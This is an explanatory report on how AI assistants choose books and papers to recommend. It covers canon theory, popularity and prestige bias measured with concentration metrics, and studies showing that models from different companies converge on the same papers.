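# How language models build reading lists on contested topics, and whose canon they reproduce

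## What a reading list does and how an assistant makes one

A reading list is a short selection of works for someone learning about a subject. Teachers, librarians and reviewers have long made these lists, and people now ask AI assistants for them too. An assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. When informed people disagree about a subject, the assistant's answer can determine which authors and opinions a newcomer encounters first.

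Five Books is a website that interviews experts about the best books in their fields. About once a year it makes an exception and puts its questions to ChatGPT. The site's editor, Sophie Roell (2026), in *The Best AI Books in 2026*, asked for books on artificial intelligence and got these five:

- *Co-Intelligence* by Ethan Mollick, on working alongside AI tools
- *Empire of AI* by Karen Hao, a reported account of OpenAI and of power in the industry
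- *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superhuman AI would kill humanity
- *The AI Ideal* by Niklas Lidströmer, on the ideas behind AI governance
- *Genesis* by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, on what AI means for how humans understand themselves

ChatGPT picked *Co-Intelligence* for a reader with time for only one book, saying it was the most practical. Roell also asked about its criteria, and ChatGPT listed six: timeliness, a range of perspectives, authors with authority and a distinctive view, accessibility to a general reader, "conversation value", and fit with what Five Books had already covered, so that the list would not rehash "the standard AI canon".

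A model produces its explanation the same way it produces the list, as text that suits the question, so those criteria shouldn't be read as a record of how the list came about. The site's first attempt, from January 2023, shows how loose the connection can be. *The best books on Artificial Intelligence* (Frost and Roell, 2024) reports that ChatGPT then gave popularity, critical acclaim and use in university courses among its reasons. But its fifth book changed between attempts, from a programming textbook by George Luger to Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a book about human psychology. All the authors were men. When the interviewers got ChatGPT to name some AI books by women and asked why none had made the top five, it answered that the list was meant to be general and suitable for newcomers. That is an odd reason, since the list began with a textbook of about 1,200 pages and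 left out books such as Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*.

### Why selection matters more on a contested topic

Nobody can read everything, so every reader needs some way to choose. On a settled subject the choice matters little, because two competent linear algebra textbooks teach the same theorems and a student can learn the subject from either.

A contested topic is one on which well-informed people defend opposing answers, or positions. Books on such a topic reach different conclusions, so reading one is a poor substitute for reading another. Newcomers are also unlikely to notice what a reading list leaves out, because people who need the list usually don't already know which positions exist and who defends them.

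The 2026 list contains an example. Yudkowsky and Soares take one side of a live dispute, and ChatGPT's descriptions present none of the other four books as a reply to them. Objections came up only when Roell asked whether there were any. The answer then described critics who think the book overstates the likelihood of extinction, who expect AI failures to be partial and gradual, or who consider a halt to development politically unrealistic. It named no critic and no book by one. Roell edits a site about books and knew to ask; a reader who took the five titles and went to the library would have had the case for one position and no pointer to its opponents. (How much room each position deserves is a separate problem, which encyclopedia editors discuss under the name of due weight.)

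### Canons, by institution or by merit

This report uses "canon", as in ChatGPT's phrase "the standard AI canon", to mean the set of works that a community treats as the ones to know by teaching, citing and repeatedly mentioning them. *The Literary Canons of Large-Language Models* (Toro Isaza and Kopp, 2025) traces the narrower literary sense to 1929 in the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines it as the body of works traditionally considered the most important and worthy of study. The paper also quotes the critic Richard Ohmann's shorter definition, a "shared understanding of what literature is worth preserving".

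In *Cultural Capital*, the literary scholar John Guillory (1993) shifted attention from the social groups a canon represents to the institutions that hand it on. Where others discuss the canon's inclusions and exclusions, he proposes in his preface to discuss the school and "the institutional forms of syllabus and curriculum" (quoted in Snyder 1994). Schools preserve works by teaching them, and they also regulate access to cultural capital, the knowledge and taste that bring social standing. On this account, people never see the whole canon, only particular syllabuses, and a syllabus "begins with selections" rather than with a process of elimination (quoted in *Allegories of Multiculturalism*, U.S. Intellectual History Blog, 2013). A work's absence from a list is therefore weak evidence that anyone considered and rejected it.

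The blog's reviewer objects that Guillory neglects the *Great Books of the Western World*. The publisher of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* sold this set as the essential works, and the set's promoters taught reading outside the classroom. The objection has some force here because an AI assistant also makes lists outside the school. A list-maker can also make a canon without intending to. *Canonicity*, a chapter of the 2023 book *The Problem of Literary Value*, describes a gap between what literature teachers are willing to claim they do, such as assembling reading lists, and what they in fact do, which is make canons.

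The opposing view is that canonical works earn their place. Harold Bloom defended it in *The Western Canon* (1994), and New Learning Online's *Bloom on the Western Canon* reprints long passages from the book. Bloom writes that a work enters the canon "only by aesthetic strength", and he credits Milton's place in it first to Milton himself and then to the strong poets who came after him. An older form of the argument relies on how long works last. In his essay on the standard of taste, reprinted in *Readings in the History of Æsthetics*, David Hume observes that Homer pleased Athens and Rome and was still admired in Paris and London two thousand years later, despite every change of government, religion and language.

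The two accounts are hard to tell apart by looking at lists, since both predict that the same works will keep appearing. They differ on whether a work would still be famous if schools and publishers had promoted a different one. The merit view is less useful for contested topics than for poetry, because aesthetic strength does not make a position correct, and it is too early to know whether books as recent as those on the 2026 list will last.

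### The Matthew effect

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton described how fame can grow without a matching difference in merit. Drawing largely on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, he argued that well-known scientists receive more recognition than lesser-known ones for comparable work. He found this mainly in joint papers by scientists of unequal standing and in discoveries that several people made independently. The name refers to a passage in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more.

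Merton then turned from credit to reading. According to figures he cites, each chemist read about half of 1 percent of the articles in chemistry journals. Readers with so many articles to choose from look for cues, and an author's reputation is a convenient one. A study by the American Psychological Association attributed between 15 and 23 percent of psychologists' choices of article to who the authors were. Readers expect a famous author's paper to matter, so they read it more carefully and get more out of it, which can confirm their expectation.

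Merton thought this partly useful, because it helps important work get noticed quickly. He also described a case where it plainly went wrong: a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected a paper by Lord Rayleigh when his name was missing from it, then found merit in the paper after learning he had written it. Merton's evidence was mostly testimony, and he called his hypothesis about visibility tentative. Here, the Matthew effect means the tendency of well-known work to gain further attention because it is well known. That cause is hard to establish, since good work also attracts attention for its quality.

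### From memory or with a search

An assistant can produce a list in two ways, and the selection happens in different places.

When a model makes a list from memory, it uses only what it learned in training. The developer trains it on a collection of text, repeatedly adjusting it to make the words that actually come next more probable. Titles that often appear near phrases like "best books on AI" become likely continuations of such phrases. Toro Isaza and Kopp describe a model's canon as the authors and titles with high probability around relevant words. They add that the training text need not include the book itself. A Wikipedia article, review or forum thread that mentions it is enough. Developers then usually train the model further to give answers that people rate as helpful, which can shift the probabilities again.

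Given a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, often with some randomness, adds it to the answer and repeats the process. The model writes each title this way, and each finished title changes the probabilities of those that follow.

Most of the selection happens before anyone asks for a list, when people write about some works and ignore others, and when developers decide which texts to train on. The rest happens when the model samples its answer, which is probably why ChatGPT's fifth book changed between attempts. The system doesn't have to list the available works and rule some out, so there may be no rejected candidates to inspect. No step checks that a title exists either, so an invented reference can get onto a list.

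A search-assisted list adds several steps:

1. The model turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns a ranked set of pages from its index.
3. The model, or the software around it, picks some of those pages, and their text joins the question in the model's input.
4. The model writes the list, using titles from the pages and titles it learned in training.

Each of these steps leaves some works out. A query for "best AI books" tends to return other people's lists, while a query for critics of the extinction argument will return different pages. A work that ranks low in step 2 may never reach step 4. What the model learned in training still influences how it words the query and which titles it takes from the pages.

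Five Books published lists of ChatGPT's recommendations from before and after it could search the web. In 2023 ChatGPT could not browse, and its information stopped in 2021. The three books for general readers on that list date from 2011, 2014 and 2015, which fits the idea that memory favours works that have been mentioned for years, though one list is weak evidence. In the interview *The Best AI Books in 2025* (Roell, 2025), ChatGPT's answer was that it could search the web in real time, and three of its five books had come out in 2024. The model had also changed, so search may not fully explain the newer titles. The interview prints no queries or sources, so a reader cannot tell which titles came from a page and which from memory. Both lists included *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook first published in 1995.

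### Popularity bias needs a baseline

Popularity bias means selecting already famous works more often than a stated baseline would, so whether an assistant shows it depends on the baseline. Suppose a subject has 20 available works, and the best-known one makes up 20 of every 100 selections an assistant makes. Under the indifferent baseline, where every work is equally likely to be chosen, it would make up 5, so the assistant selects it four times as often as that baseline would. But if the same work fills 25 of every 100 places on university syllabuses for the subject, the assistant selects it less often than a baseline drawn from those syllabuses would.

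The indifferent baseline, which selects works at random, is a zero point for comparison, not a good way to choose a newcomer's reading. It is useful because it doesn't reflect anyone's earlier judgment. A syllabus baseline shows whether an assistant concentrates its choices more than teachers do, but teachers are also subject to the Matthew effect.

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) provides a carefully stated baseline for the related task of citation. The experiment gives a model real papers, hides the details that signal prestige, and limits how many the model can cite. It then repeats every choice with no preference among the same papers and compares the two results. This isolates the last step of a search-assisted answer, choosing among works already retrieved.

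### Measuring how far selections bunch

Two numbers summarize how concentrated a set of selections is. The top-decile share is the share of all selections that goes to the most-selected tenth of works:

top-decile share = selections of the most-selected tenth of works ÷ all selections

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squared shares of all works:

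HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first work's share of the selections, s₂ the second's, and so on. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones.

Suppose twenty people each ask an assistant for five different works on a subject with twenty available works, for a total of 100 selections. Two works appear on every list and get 20 selections each, four works get 8 each, and the other fourteen get 2 each. The top tenth is two works, so the top-decile share is (20 + 20) ÷ 100, or 40 percent. The HHI is 2 × 0.20² + 4 × 0.08² + 14 × 0.02² = 0.0800 + 0.0256 + 0.0056 = 0.1112. The inverse of the HHI is about 9, so the selections are as concentrated as if nine works had shared them equally.

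| How the 100 selections fall | Top-decile share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Every work gets 5 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Two works get 20 each, four get 8, fourteen get 2 | 40% | 0.111 |
| All twenty lists are identical, so five works get 20 each | 40% | 0.200 |

The last two rows have the same top-decile share, although in one of them fifteen works no longer appear on any list. The HHI is different for the two rows. Neither number measures fame, since twenty identical lists of obscure pamphlets would also have a top-decile share of 40 percent and an HHI of 0.200. To show popularity bias, a researcher has to establish separately that the favoured works were already well known.

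The first row also differs slightly from what an indifferent assistant would produce. If each of the twenty lists were a random draw of five works, chance would give some works 8 or 9 selections and others 2 or 3. The top two works would take about 17 percent of the selections on average, and the HHI would average 0.0575. An assistant that scored 17 percent would have shown no favouritism, so it helps to compare an assistant's choices with random draws from the same set of works.

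Real studies often lack a full list of the available works. Toro Isaza and Kopp collected 30,302 title-and-author pairs from four models and found 2,238 different titles among them. The average title came up 13.5 times but the median title only twice, because a few very frequent titles pulled the average up. The count leaves out novels that no model named, so a top-decile share calculated from the named titles alone will understate how concentrated the choice was among all the novels a reader could have been given.

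## Reference lists written from memory

Researchers have tested language models on academic citation much more than on reading lists. The tasks are similar because in both, someone describes a subject and the model names works to consult. Citation is easier to study, because every published paper comes with a list that its human authors chose. But authors cite works to back up particular sentences, often for readers who already know the field, while a reading list is for someone who doesn't.

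### Two experiments with published papers

In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2024), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues took papers from four AI and machine-learning conferences, anonymized the citations in the text, and asked GPT-4 which works belonged there. GPT-4 had no search tool, and it could not have memorized the reference lists because the papers came out after its training data ended. Its suggestions closely resembled the human choices but were more skewed toward highly cited papers.

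The bias toward highly cited papers remained after the researchers controlled for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors. Year and venue could have explained it, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and papers in leading venues have more readers. The bias also appeared with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, whose training data did include the papers.

In a larger experiment, reported in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 10,000 papers published in highly ranked journals from 1999 to 2021, in subjects from physics to philosophy. They gave GPT-4o each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked for references "that would be relevant to this paper", as many as the paper really had. The real lists contained 274,951 references in total,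 and GPT-4o produced 274,497.

Only 116,939 of GPT-4o's references, or 43 percent, matched a record in SciSciNet, a large database of publications. The matching was strict, so it missed some real references. When the researchers checked 100 references by hand, all 42 matched ones were real, and so were 5 of the 58 unmatched ones. The citation results use only the matched references, because an invented reference has no citations to count.

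About 90 percent of the matched references were in the top 10 percent of papers in their field and year by citations, and over 60 percent were in the top 1 percent. Human authors also favour highly cited papers, but the share of their references in the top 1 percent was less than half of GPT-4o's. When the researchers compared the median citation counts of each paper's suggested and real references, the suggestions had higher counts in every field.

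The gap persisted when the researchers counted only citations from a work's first five or ten years, and when they compared works published in the same year. Books collect many citations, and GPT-4o suggested more of them than the authors had cited, but this did not explain the whole gap, because even the journal articles it suggested were about as highly cited as the books on the human lists.

The invented references were harder to account for. If GPT-4o tends to garble obscure papers and reproduce famous ones correctly, discarding the garbled references leaves mostly famous papers. To offset this, the researchers compared GPT-4o's real references with only the most-cited human ones. Where GPT-4o had produced 8 real references for a paper with 20, for example, they used the paper's own 8 most-cited references. GPT-4o's were still more highly cited, but the difference was no longer statistically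 significant in history, philosophy, geography, geology or medicine. Philosophy contributed only 15 papers, so a real gap could easily have gone undetected there. Medicine was one of the largest groups, so a small sample doesn't explain its result.

Few of the 10,000 papers came from the humanities and social sciences, where many contested topics belong, so the result is weaker evidence about those topics. However, a higher share of GPT-4o's references in these fields were real, partly because the fields cite older works, which GPT-4o got right more often.

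Besides famous papers, GPT-4o tended to suggest papers with short titles and few authors, published in prestigious journals. *Cell* and *JAMA* were among the ten journals it named most often, while the large open-access journal *PLOS ONE* made the top ten only for human authors. Only 8.78 percent of its real suggestions appeared in the reference list of the paper in question, so it wasn't reciting lists it had seen. But 28.7 percent of them overlapped between different papers, which Algaba and colleagues interpret as a preference for a recurring set of works. Human authors also cite the same works as each other, so without a comparable figure for them, we can't tell whether GPT-4o's suggestions overlap more.

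### Why famous papers come up so often

One explanation is that highly cited papers appear more often in the training text, since thousands of bibliographies list them. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) proposes that models can therefore recall such papers word for word and tend to invent details for rarely mentioned ones. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models answer a question more accurately when more training documents are relevant to it. The preference for short titles and few authors also fits this explanation, because long strings are harder to learn and reproduce without a mistake. However, OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's training text, so outsiders can't count how often each paper appears in it.

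A second explanation is that models have learned how people cite. In the larger experiment, the references GPT-4o suggested cited one another in much the same pattern as the human references did, while random references from the same field did not. But if the model were only imitating people, its habits would match theirs, and instead it exaggerated them.

The way a model chooses its words could produce the overshoot. Suppose 30 of every 100 authors who need a reference for some claim cite paper A, and seven other papers get 10 citations each. A model that copied these proportions would name A 30 times in 100, but one that always wrote the most likely title would name A every time, even though it had learned the human proportions perfectly. Real systems usually fall between the two. The first two explanations are also hard to separate, because the bibliographies that record human habits are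 the same text that makes a title frequent.

The third possibility is that famous papers are often the right answer. The prompt asked for relevant works, and a paper may have many citations because it is the most useful one on its subject. Algaba and colleagues measured similarity in meaning numerically and found that the suggested titles were about as close to the citing paper's subject as the titles its authors had cited. So GPT-4o was not suggesting famous papers regardless of topic. But the measure shows only whether a title is on topic, not whether the work is worth reading, and GPT-4o's invented references scored slightly higher on it than its real ones.

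The controls don't rule out any of the three explanations. They show that the model wasn't only favoring older papers, shorter titles, particular team sizes or better venues, but they don't show whether it chose a paper for its fame or for the qualities that made it famous. Testing that requires an experiment that changes a paper's fame but not its content.

*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prestige affects which papers models recommend, although it supplied the papers in the prompt instead of having models recall them from memory. The researchers gave eight models a research question and ten real computer-science papers, and asked for the best one. Each paper came with its abstract, venue, citation count, and its authors' affiliations and publication records. The researchers then swapped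 the prestige details between high- and low-prestige papers, keeping titles and abstracts the same. The models' pick changed in 39.2 percent of cases overall, and in 22 to 27 percent for the three leading commercial models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash).

Some of those changes are probably due to chance, since a model at its default settings may answer the same question differently twice. The distribution of picks is better evidence. High-prestige papers made up 30 percent of the candidates but received 52.1 percent of the picks when models saw their real details. After the swap, the same abstracts received 32.5 percent, close to their share of the candidates. This suggests that models don't pick famous papers only for their content.

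The researchers also inflated the details of middling papers, which had a much weaker effect. The models chose those papers only 1.06 times as often as expected by chance, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. Visible prestige may therefore influence the leading models less than the headline figure suggests. It also can't be the only cause of bunching, since *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* found that models converged on the same papers with all such details hidden.

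Jinadu and colleagues also told the models to ignore prestige and judge only the abstract. The share of changed picks fell from 44.2 to 31.4 percent. Mentions of prestige in the models' explanations fell much further, from 31.6 to 7.6 percent, which is another reason not to rely on a model's account of its own criteria.

### Newer models and other baselines

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models used in both Algaba experiments. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, ran a similar test on six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They removed 63,944 citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology that appeared after the models' training data ended. They gave each model the neighbouring sentences, the section heading, and the paper's title, venue and year, and asked it to name as many works as the authors had cited.

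The models' references had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the human ones. These ratios compare geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very highly cited papers. The ratio for GPT-5.1 was 3.59, so the preference for highly cited work clearly persisted after GPT-4o, though GPT-5.1 is no longer OpenAI's newest model either.

The results also suggest that the gap does not come mainly from discarding garbled references to obscure papers and keeping those to famous ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the fewest unmatched references of any model, with 81.9 percent matching a real record, compared with 86.7 percent for the human authors. If discarding references caused most of the gap, DeepSeek's should have been one of the smallest, but it was the largest, at 4.45.

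Another experiment used a prompt much closer to a request for a reading list. In *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers*, Tian, Liu and Bu (2024) told ChatGPT, Claude and Tsinghua University's GLM that they wanted to understand research in a field and asked for 50 real papers. The fields were machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning and natural language processing. The researchers had also tried interdisciplinary topics such as AI in healthcare and ethical AI, but dropped them because most of the papers were fake. Ethical AI is the most obviously contested of those topics.

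In the four remaining fields, the papers the models recommended had fewer citations on average than the 50 "classic" papers the researchers used for comparison. *Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of the study, says in its abstract that models tend to recommend papers with more citations, but its results reject that hypothesis.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the Algaba results, because the baseline is different. Tian and colleagues compiled their comparison list by sorting papers by citations and then screening them by hand, so a model could hardly beat it on citations. They also counted any recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations as false, which removed obscure papers from the models' lists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten models, used a much lower baseline, comparing the models' real references with the median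 paper in the field.

| Study | What the models' references were compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | The median paper in each of four fields | Medians of 359 to 1,132 citations, against 50 to 100 |
| Algaba and colleagues, 10,000 papers | Works the authors cited | More citations in every field |
| Liu and colleagues | Works the authors cited in the same sentence | 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations |
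| Tian and colleagues | 50 papers chosen largely for their citations | Fewer citations |

The models choose works that are better known than those researchers cite, but less well known than a field's most famous works. That may be about right for a newcomer to a settled field. On a contested topic, citation counts don't show which positions the works defend, and none of these four comparisons measured that.

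### Which authors benefit

*Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) tested whether the gender of an author's name affects which papers a model selects. The experiment used 660 articles from 22 fields. For each article, it gave four models a pool of 20, 30 or 48 works that the article cited and usually asked for the 10 most relevant. It replaced the authors' names with clearly male or clearly female ones and rotated them, so that the same work appeared under both.

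GPT-4o selected papers with male names more often whenever the pool was unbalanced. He measured the difference as

(male selection rate − female selection rate) ÷ (male selection rate + female selection rate)

which is 0 when the rates are equal and 1 when the model selects only men. When He compared men in the minority with women in the minority, GPT-4o scored 0.042, meaning that it selected the men's papers about 9 percent more often. With each gender in the majority, the difference was about 2 percent. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku mostly favoured whichever gender was more common in the pool. An instruction to treat authors neutrally had little effect.

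These differences are much smaller than the ones for citations. No model showed a significant difference when the pool was half male and half female, although a simple preference for male names ought to show up there too. The makeup of the pool seems to matter in a way the experiment doesn't explain.

Tian and colleagues also asked their models for 50 important scholars in each field. The scholars named did not differ significantly in gender, race or country from those on a list of 50 leading scholars. He describes such biases as less pronounced in models' output, or even slightly corrected. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because matching a comparison list that was itself mostly men reproduces the existing imbalance, and lists of 50 names are too short to rule out a modest difference.

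Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, built a benchmark called LLMScholarBench and used it to audit how 22 models recommend physicists. Recommending people differs from recommending books, but the audit tests what a user can do about a narrow list. Twice a day for a month, the researchers asked the models for experts by criteria including field, decade and seniority. They checked the names against American Physical Society publication records and inferred gender and ethnicity from the names, an imperfect method.

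None of the remedies increased diversity while keeping the lists accurate. Raising the models' randomness setting changed the names but didn't make the lists more diverse. Asking for a balanced list increased diversity but also produced more names that matched no real physicist. Web search, which the researchers tested only on Google's Gemini models, kept accuracy high but made the lists less diverse in gender and ethnicity.

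Invented references also favour established authors. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examined invented references that appeared in published research and named real authors. Those authors had 68.8 percent more publications and 58.3 percent more citations than authors named in comparable real references.

### Why researchers who use models cite less famous work

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues found that researchers who use language models cite fewer famous papers. If models recommend famous papers, these researchers would be expected to cite more of them. The study is the strongest evidence against the worry that AI assistants will narrow what people read.

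The first part of the study looked at reading, using records of 246 million views and downloads of papers on the preprint server arXiv, including the site each reader came from. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search tool that used GPT-4. The researchers compared how reading changed after the release among people arriving from Bing and people arriving from Google, so that any trend common to both would cancel out. Bing's readers opened books at a 26.3 percent higher rate after the release, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and had fewer citations. The records don't show whether readers from Bing had used the chat tool.

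The second part examined citations in 2.1 million preprints from three repositories. The researchers used a statistical detector to find abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write, and counted an author as an adopter from their first such paper. They then compared each adopter's references before and after that paper with those of similar non-adopters. Adopters became 11.9 percent more likely to cite books, although this result was not significant in the social-science repository. The works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average and had 2.34 percent less citation impact.

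Algaba and colleagues measured which references a model suggests when it works alone from memory, while Kusumegi and colleagues measured what people read and cite when they have a model available. There are at least three ways both results could be true.

Bing Chat searched the web before answering, so it could find recent and obscure works that a model would struggle to recall. Other search tools may not help in the same way, since web search made the lists of physicists less diverse.

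Adopters may also have chosen their references themselves, since the detector counts authors as adopters even if they used a model only to polish their English. A rough calculation suggests that few references came straight from a model's memory. Kusumegi and colleagues averaged the logarithms of citation counts. If adopters had taken one reference in twenty from a model's memory, and these had three times as many citations as the works they replaced, the average would have risen by a factor of 3^(1/20), or about 5.6 percent. It fell by 2.34 percent, so either adopters took a smaller share of references from memory or something else more than offset the effect.

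The third is who adopts a model and when. The study compares authors with their own earlier work, which rules out lasting differences between people as an explanation, but not changes that coincide with adoption. For example, someone who moves into an unfamiliar field may start using a model and citing different literature in the same month. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established cause and effect. Their data also end in June 2024, before models could carry out long searches on their own.

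The wider range of references may not be an improvement. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) likewise found that papers written with a model's help cite more works on more varied topics, but warns that some of those citations may have little to do with the argument. Researchers know enough to reject a poor suggestion and look for a better one, but a newcomer may not.

People sometimes set a third study against these findings, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), which *Nature* later published. The researchers analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics than papers that did not, and scientists engaged 22 percent less with one another's work. Individual scientists who used AI published more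 and received more citations. The researchers' main explanation is that AI methods suit problems that already have plenty of data, so scientists who use them gather around those problems.

In this study, "AI" mostly means older machine learning, such as programs that classify images or find patterns in measurements. Scientists used it to do the research itself, which is different from asking an assistant what to read. Hao and colleagues also looked at the period since large language models appeared and found a similar pattern, but they call that part of the analysis preliminary.

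## Choosing among papers with the names removed

Models may still favour the same papers when they can't see author names or citation counts. Sina Alemohammad, Denghui Zhang and colleagues tested this in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, published in August 2026, and found strong agreement even between models from different companies.

The experiment used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. This is a technical topic, not a public dispute. The papers dated from 2015 to 2022 and had 50 to 500 citations each, which excluded the field's classics and papers that hardly anyone had noticed. The researchers kept each paper's title and abstract, replaced the authors' names with a made-up surname, assigned a random year, and hid the citation count and venue.

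Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each received 120 prompts. Half asked for a short review of the topic, and half asked for a piece arguing a position on it. Each prompt came with a panel of 30 papers drawn at random from the 120 papers, and the model could cite at most 10 of them. All the models received the same panels. Each paper appeared in about 30 panels, alongside different papers each time. The researchers discarded citations that matched no paper on the panel, which were at most 1.2 percent of any model's citations.

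### The selection formula and the indifferent baseline

Alemohammad and colleagues describe each choice as a weighted draw. Every paper on the panel has a weight, and papers that the model favours have larger weights. To find how likely the model is to choose a particular set of papers, multiply the weights of the papers in that set, then divide by the total of the same products for every possible set of that size:

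Pr(C) = (product of wⱼ over the papers j in C) ÷ (sum of the same product over every set of k papers on the panel)

Here C is the chosen set, wⱼ is the weight of paper j, and k is the number of papers chosen.

Suppose a panel has three papers, X, Y and Z, with weights 2, 1 and 1, and the model chooses two. The products of the weights are 2 for X and Y, 2 for X and Z, and 1 for Y and Z, which add up to 5. The model therefore chooses X with probability 4/5 and each of Y and Z with probability 3/5.

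The indifferent baseline gives every paper equal weight, so each of the three papers would have a 2/3 probability of being chosen, and each paper on a real panel of 30 would have a probability of 10/30. To simulate this, the researchers randomly drew as many papers from each model's panels as the model had cited, and did so 150 times. Chance alone produces a top-decile share of 15.6 percent.

### How far the choices bunched

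All eleven models concentrated their citations much more than the baseline. Their top-decile shares ranged from 23.3 to 30.2 percent. Each model left between 2 and 20 of the 120 papers uncited in every panel where they appeared. The table shows six of the models.

| Selector | Top-decile share | Papers never chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 20 |
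| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 2 |
| Indifferent baseline | 15.6% | 0 |

The HHI results are similar. The models' values ranged from 0.0120 to 0.0157, equivalent to the citations being split equally among 83 papers at the low end and 64 at the high end. The baseline's value was 0.0091, equivalent to an equal split among 110 papers.

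The smallest and oldest models were closest to the baseline. Among the others, capability predicted concentration poorly. GPT-5 mini's choices were slightly more concentrated than GPT-5's, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's were more concentrated than those of the larger Claude Opus 4.8. All three companies have since released stronger models, but these results give no reason to expect them to choose more evenly.

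### Could the missing papers be bad luck?

Suppose a model cites a random third of the papers on every panel. A paper that appears in 30 panels has a 2/3 chance of going uncited each time, so the chance that it is never cited is (2/3)³⁰, or about 5 in a million. Some papers appear in fewer panels, which raises the average chance to about 3 in 100,000. Across 120 papers, random choice would leave about 0.004 papers uncited on average, while the real models left 2 to 20.

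Perhaps a model cites more generously in some prompts than in others. Alemohammad and colleagues prove that this can't explain the missing papers either, because it makes them less likely. Take a paper that appears in two panels. If the model cites a third of the papers both times, the chance that it misses this one twice is 2/3 × 2/3, or 44 percent. If the model cites nothing the first time and two-thirds the second time, its average is the same, but the chance falls to 1 × 1/3, or 33 percent. Equal generosity therefore gives the highest possible chance:

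chance that a paper is shown but never chosen ≤ [(1 − sR)ᴹ − (1 − s)ᴹ] ÷ [1 − (1 − s)ᴹ]

M is the number of prompts (120), s is the chance that a panel includes the paper (0.25), and R is the average rate at which the model cites papers it is shown (about 0.33). The terms with (1 − s)ᴹ account for papers that never appear on a panel and are negligible here.

The formula assumes that prompts are independent and applies to one paper at a time, but choosing one paper leaves fewer places for the others on its panel. The researchers therefore also simulated random choices on the actual panels 4,000 times. No simulation left more than one paper uncited.

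So every model consistently preferred or avoided certain papers. This test doesn't measure whether it had good reason to, because a reader with excellent judgment who always skipped the same weak papers would fail too.

### One preference across three companies

To compare the models, the researchers calculated a score for each paper under each model. The score is the percentage of the paper's appearances in which the model cited it, minus the percentage expected under the baseline. With a baseline of 33%, a paper that a model cited in 24 of 30 appearances would score 80 − 33, or +47 percentage points. Each model's 120 scores make up its map of preferences.

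The maps were similar. The average correlation between two models was 0.65, or 0.71 after correcting for sampling noise. Models from the same company agreed only slightly more (0.77 to 0.83) than models from different companies (0.63 to 0.70). The researchers also used principal component analysis to find the single pattern that accounted for the most variation between the models' preferences. That pattern accounted for 68 to 73 percent of the variation, and the next accounted for less than 10 percent.

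The models also agreed on individual papers. All eleven rejected a given paper on a given panel 19 percent of the time, and all eleven cited it 2.5 percent of the time. If each model had independently cited a third of the papers, those figures would have been about 1 percent and about 5 in a million.

Jinadu and colleagues found similar agreement when the models could see citation counts and affiliations. Two models given the same ten papers picked the same one 43.9 percent of the time on average, compared with about 10 percent by chance. The three leading commercial models agreed with one another more than 60 percent of the time.

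### Asking several models

If different models had different favourites, combining their lists would spread attention over more works. Alemohammad and colleagues measured the size of this effect. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 120 papers share 0.83 papers on average. Two lists by the same model, made from different random panels, shared about 0.50 papers more. When the lists came from an equal mix of all eleven models, the overlap above chance was 0.36 papers, only 28 percent lower.

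The researchers then searched for the best mix of models, choosing its proportions on half the prompts and testing them on the other half. This mix still left about 55 percent of the average model's excess. The improvement came mostly from leaving models out, since the mix used only the three of the eleven models that concentrated least. The best single model left 60 percent.

A person who asks three assistants for reading lists will still see more works than someone who asks one. But the lists will probably favour the same kinds of paper, so agreement between assistants is weak evidence that a work is essential.

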